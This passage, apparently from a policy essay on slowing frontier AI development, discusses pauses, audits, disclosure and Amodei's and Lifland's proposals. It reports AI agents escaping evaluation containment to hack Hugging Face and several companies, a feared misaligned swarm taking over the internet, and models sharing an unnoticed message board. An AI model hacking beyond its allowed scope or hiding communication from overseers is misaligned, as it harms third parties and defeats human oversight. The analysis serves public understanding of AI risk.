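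Evaluations also led to delay in a way that nobody had planned. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well the agents could break into computer systems. There were other such accidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies during a test in May, and Meta's Muse got into another after an outside testing firm's exercise accidentally gave it internet access. A dangerous-capability test needs a capable agent and something to attack, so it can cause the harm it is meant to measure if containment fails. Larsen and colleagues had warned in general terms that work to buy time carried serious risks, but their account of how evaluations would help does not mention accidents like these.

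### Demonstrations and outreach

Larsen and colleagues hoped that demonstrations of failure would make AI companies more worried, and the Hugging Face attack did worry at least one chief executive. In his September essay, Amodei said he now wanted AI to advance more slowly, partly because of the attack and partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

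This was an accident at a rival company, not a demonstration that safety researchers had designed to persuade people. Earlier papers and experiments may have helped people recognise what the accident meant. But Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016, so the outreach that Larsen and colleagues proposed cannot have caused his concern.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for preparations so that the industry could slow down if it had to. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the news from OpenAI had since made many people far more alarmed, partly because the models had been sharing an unofficial message board for months before anybody noticed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, after Amodei published his essay, the four biggest AI companies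 endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

The endorsements were not an agreement, although they look like a success for the trust-building events that Larsen and colleagues had proposed. In November, OpenAI said it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei conceded that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, much as Mau had warned in 2022.

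Safety practices may have spread more easily than restraint. Larsen and colleagues predicted that if outside audits became normal, talented researchers might refuse to work for a company that avoided them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar pressure as part of Anthropic's strategy. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this and gives no figures. If he is right, competition for staff can make companies adopt safety measures without slowing any of them down.

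### Publishing less and auditing more

Companies started to publish less, as Larsen and colleagues had recommended to slow the whole field. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, its training data and the details of its training method. It cited safety and competition, and competition would probably have been enough reason even if nobody had campaigned for secrecy. Nobody has measured how much this secrecy slowed other developers. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so any head start they get from secrecy is fairly short.

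There is also a safety argument for publishing more. In November 2026, OpenAI decided to publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. It thinks perplexity, together with other tests, could help set thresholds that no developer should cross without showing that its safeguards are good enough. Such thresholds require outsiders to know how capable each company's models are. A company could publish its perplexity figures and still withhold papers on new training methods, which reveal much more about how to build a model.

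Rules on reporting and auditing have spread too, though most don't require anyone to wait. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

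In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for much more. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), his proposals include requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could then forbid the release of any that were too dangerous.

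Such a law would restore the link between test results and delay that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, and it would apply to competitors too. It might also do a lot of good without stopping a release. A company that knows an outsider will examine its next training run has a reason to fix problems beforehand, and a company that has to report accidents gives its competitors a chance to avoid similar ones.

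### What the time is for

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were far more informative. He argued that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how society should use AI.

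This supports Larsen and colleagues' emphasis on end time and counts against using a company's lead for an early pause. It doesn't show that the early work was wasted. METR needed years to build the skills and reputation that got it invited inside AI companies, and it would have been much less useful in 2026 if Barnes had waited to start until there were models worth slowing down for.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a year or two is far too short. He doubts that researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems' help, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which has been studying how to slow AI down.

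The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing. A 2026 report that Fudan University summarised also favours a collective pause, on the grounds that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving its safety aims.

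Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do so much good. His second essay argues that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. A short delay that lets companies catch up with their own standards may do a lot of good if careful work with mostly known methods is enough, but it does very little if safety depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

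OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, adds a purpose for buying time that is largely missing from the 2022 proposal, namely letting people in general become more capable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people because they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable.

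Anthropic's latest delay shows what a company does with a few extra weeks. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to areas such as security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) harder to steal. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

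Most of this helps install protections that people already know how to build, as did OpenAI's repairs in September. Woodside wanted to count such adoption as a main benefit, and so far it is the easiest to observe. Larsen and colleagues can also claim some credit, because some of the repairs might not have happened if training had continued at full speed. But nobody has yet pointed to a major alignment discovery that a delay made possible, though the time was mainly meant for such discoveries.

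### Adding up the delay

Six weeks is about 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but the delay to AGI could be shorter than six weeks. Suppose a company would reach AGI three weeks before its nearest rival. If it pauses for six weeks and the rival carries on, AGI arrives only three weeks later. If the second-place company pauses instead, the arrival date doesn't change. A lone pause delays AGI by more than this only if it influences other companies or they had been relying on the paused company's work.

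Faster research also offsets some of the gain. If Anthropic's pace of improvement rose steadily over a year until it had doubled, the company made about 26 weeks' more progress than it would have at the old pace. A six-week halt at the doubled pace prevents 12 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace, less than half of that extra. This calculation overstates the halt's effect, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Anthropic also released several products while calling for a slower pace, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updates to Fable and Mythos in November. It did pause the general release of some newer models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

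Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait directly delays research by less than 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes them 20% faster (an invented figure), they lose about 2.3 days. If it makes them twice as fast, they lose 7. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Researchers would then lose 10 to 15 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. The delay from a rule like this therefore grows with the amount that AI speeds up research.

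### Why nobody knows what would have happened otherwise

Measuring a delay requires knowing when the event would otherwise have happened, and only the company knows its original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date for starting the training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, is some evidence that the delay is real. It said the company had recently chosen to delay the early training of a new model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blog post accepts that the company postponed something.

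Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a set of global indexes.

It is harder to establish why a company delayed training than to confirm that it did. By the time Anthropic postponed its training run, its models had hacked three organisations and a rival's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Employees across the industry had called for preparations to slow down, and Amodei had publicly promised more caution. The company was also about to sell shares to investors who might worry about an accident. Anthropic says the delay was not a response to any incident. That may be true of the immediate decision, but the Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slower pace.

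We also can't observe what would have happened if Larsen and colleagues had never written their essay and Barnes had never started her project. OpenAI's agents might still have attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI would probably still have had to stop some of its work to contain them. But if nobody had spent years developing ways to investigate AI systems, OpenAI might have restarted sooner or told the public less. METR and Redwood's most plausible contribution is to how companies respond when something goes wrong, and that kind of effect is very hard to see in any single pause.

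Habryka warned in 2022 that safety-minded people who joined AI companies could even, on balance, bring AGI closer. Amodei concedes a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company can pull others towards better practices but also accelerates the field. Anyone who counts the weeks Anthropic has held back would also have to subtract the time by which it brought AGI closer, and nobody knows how long that is.
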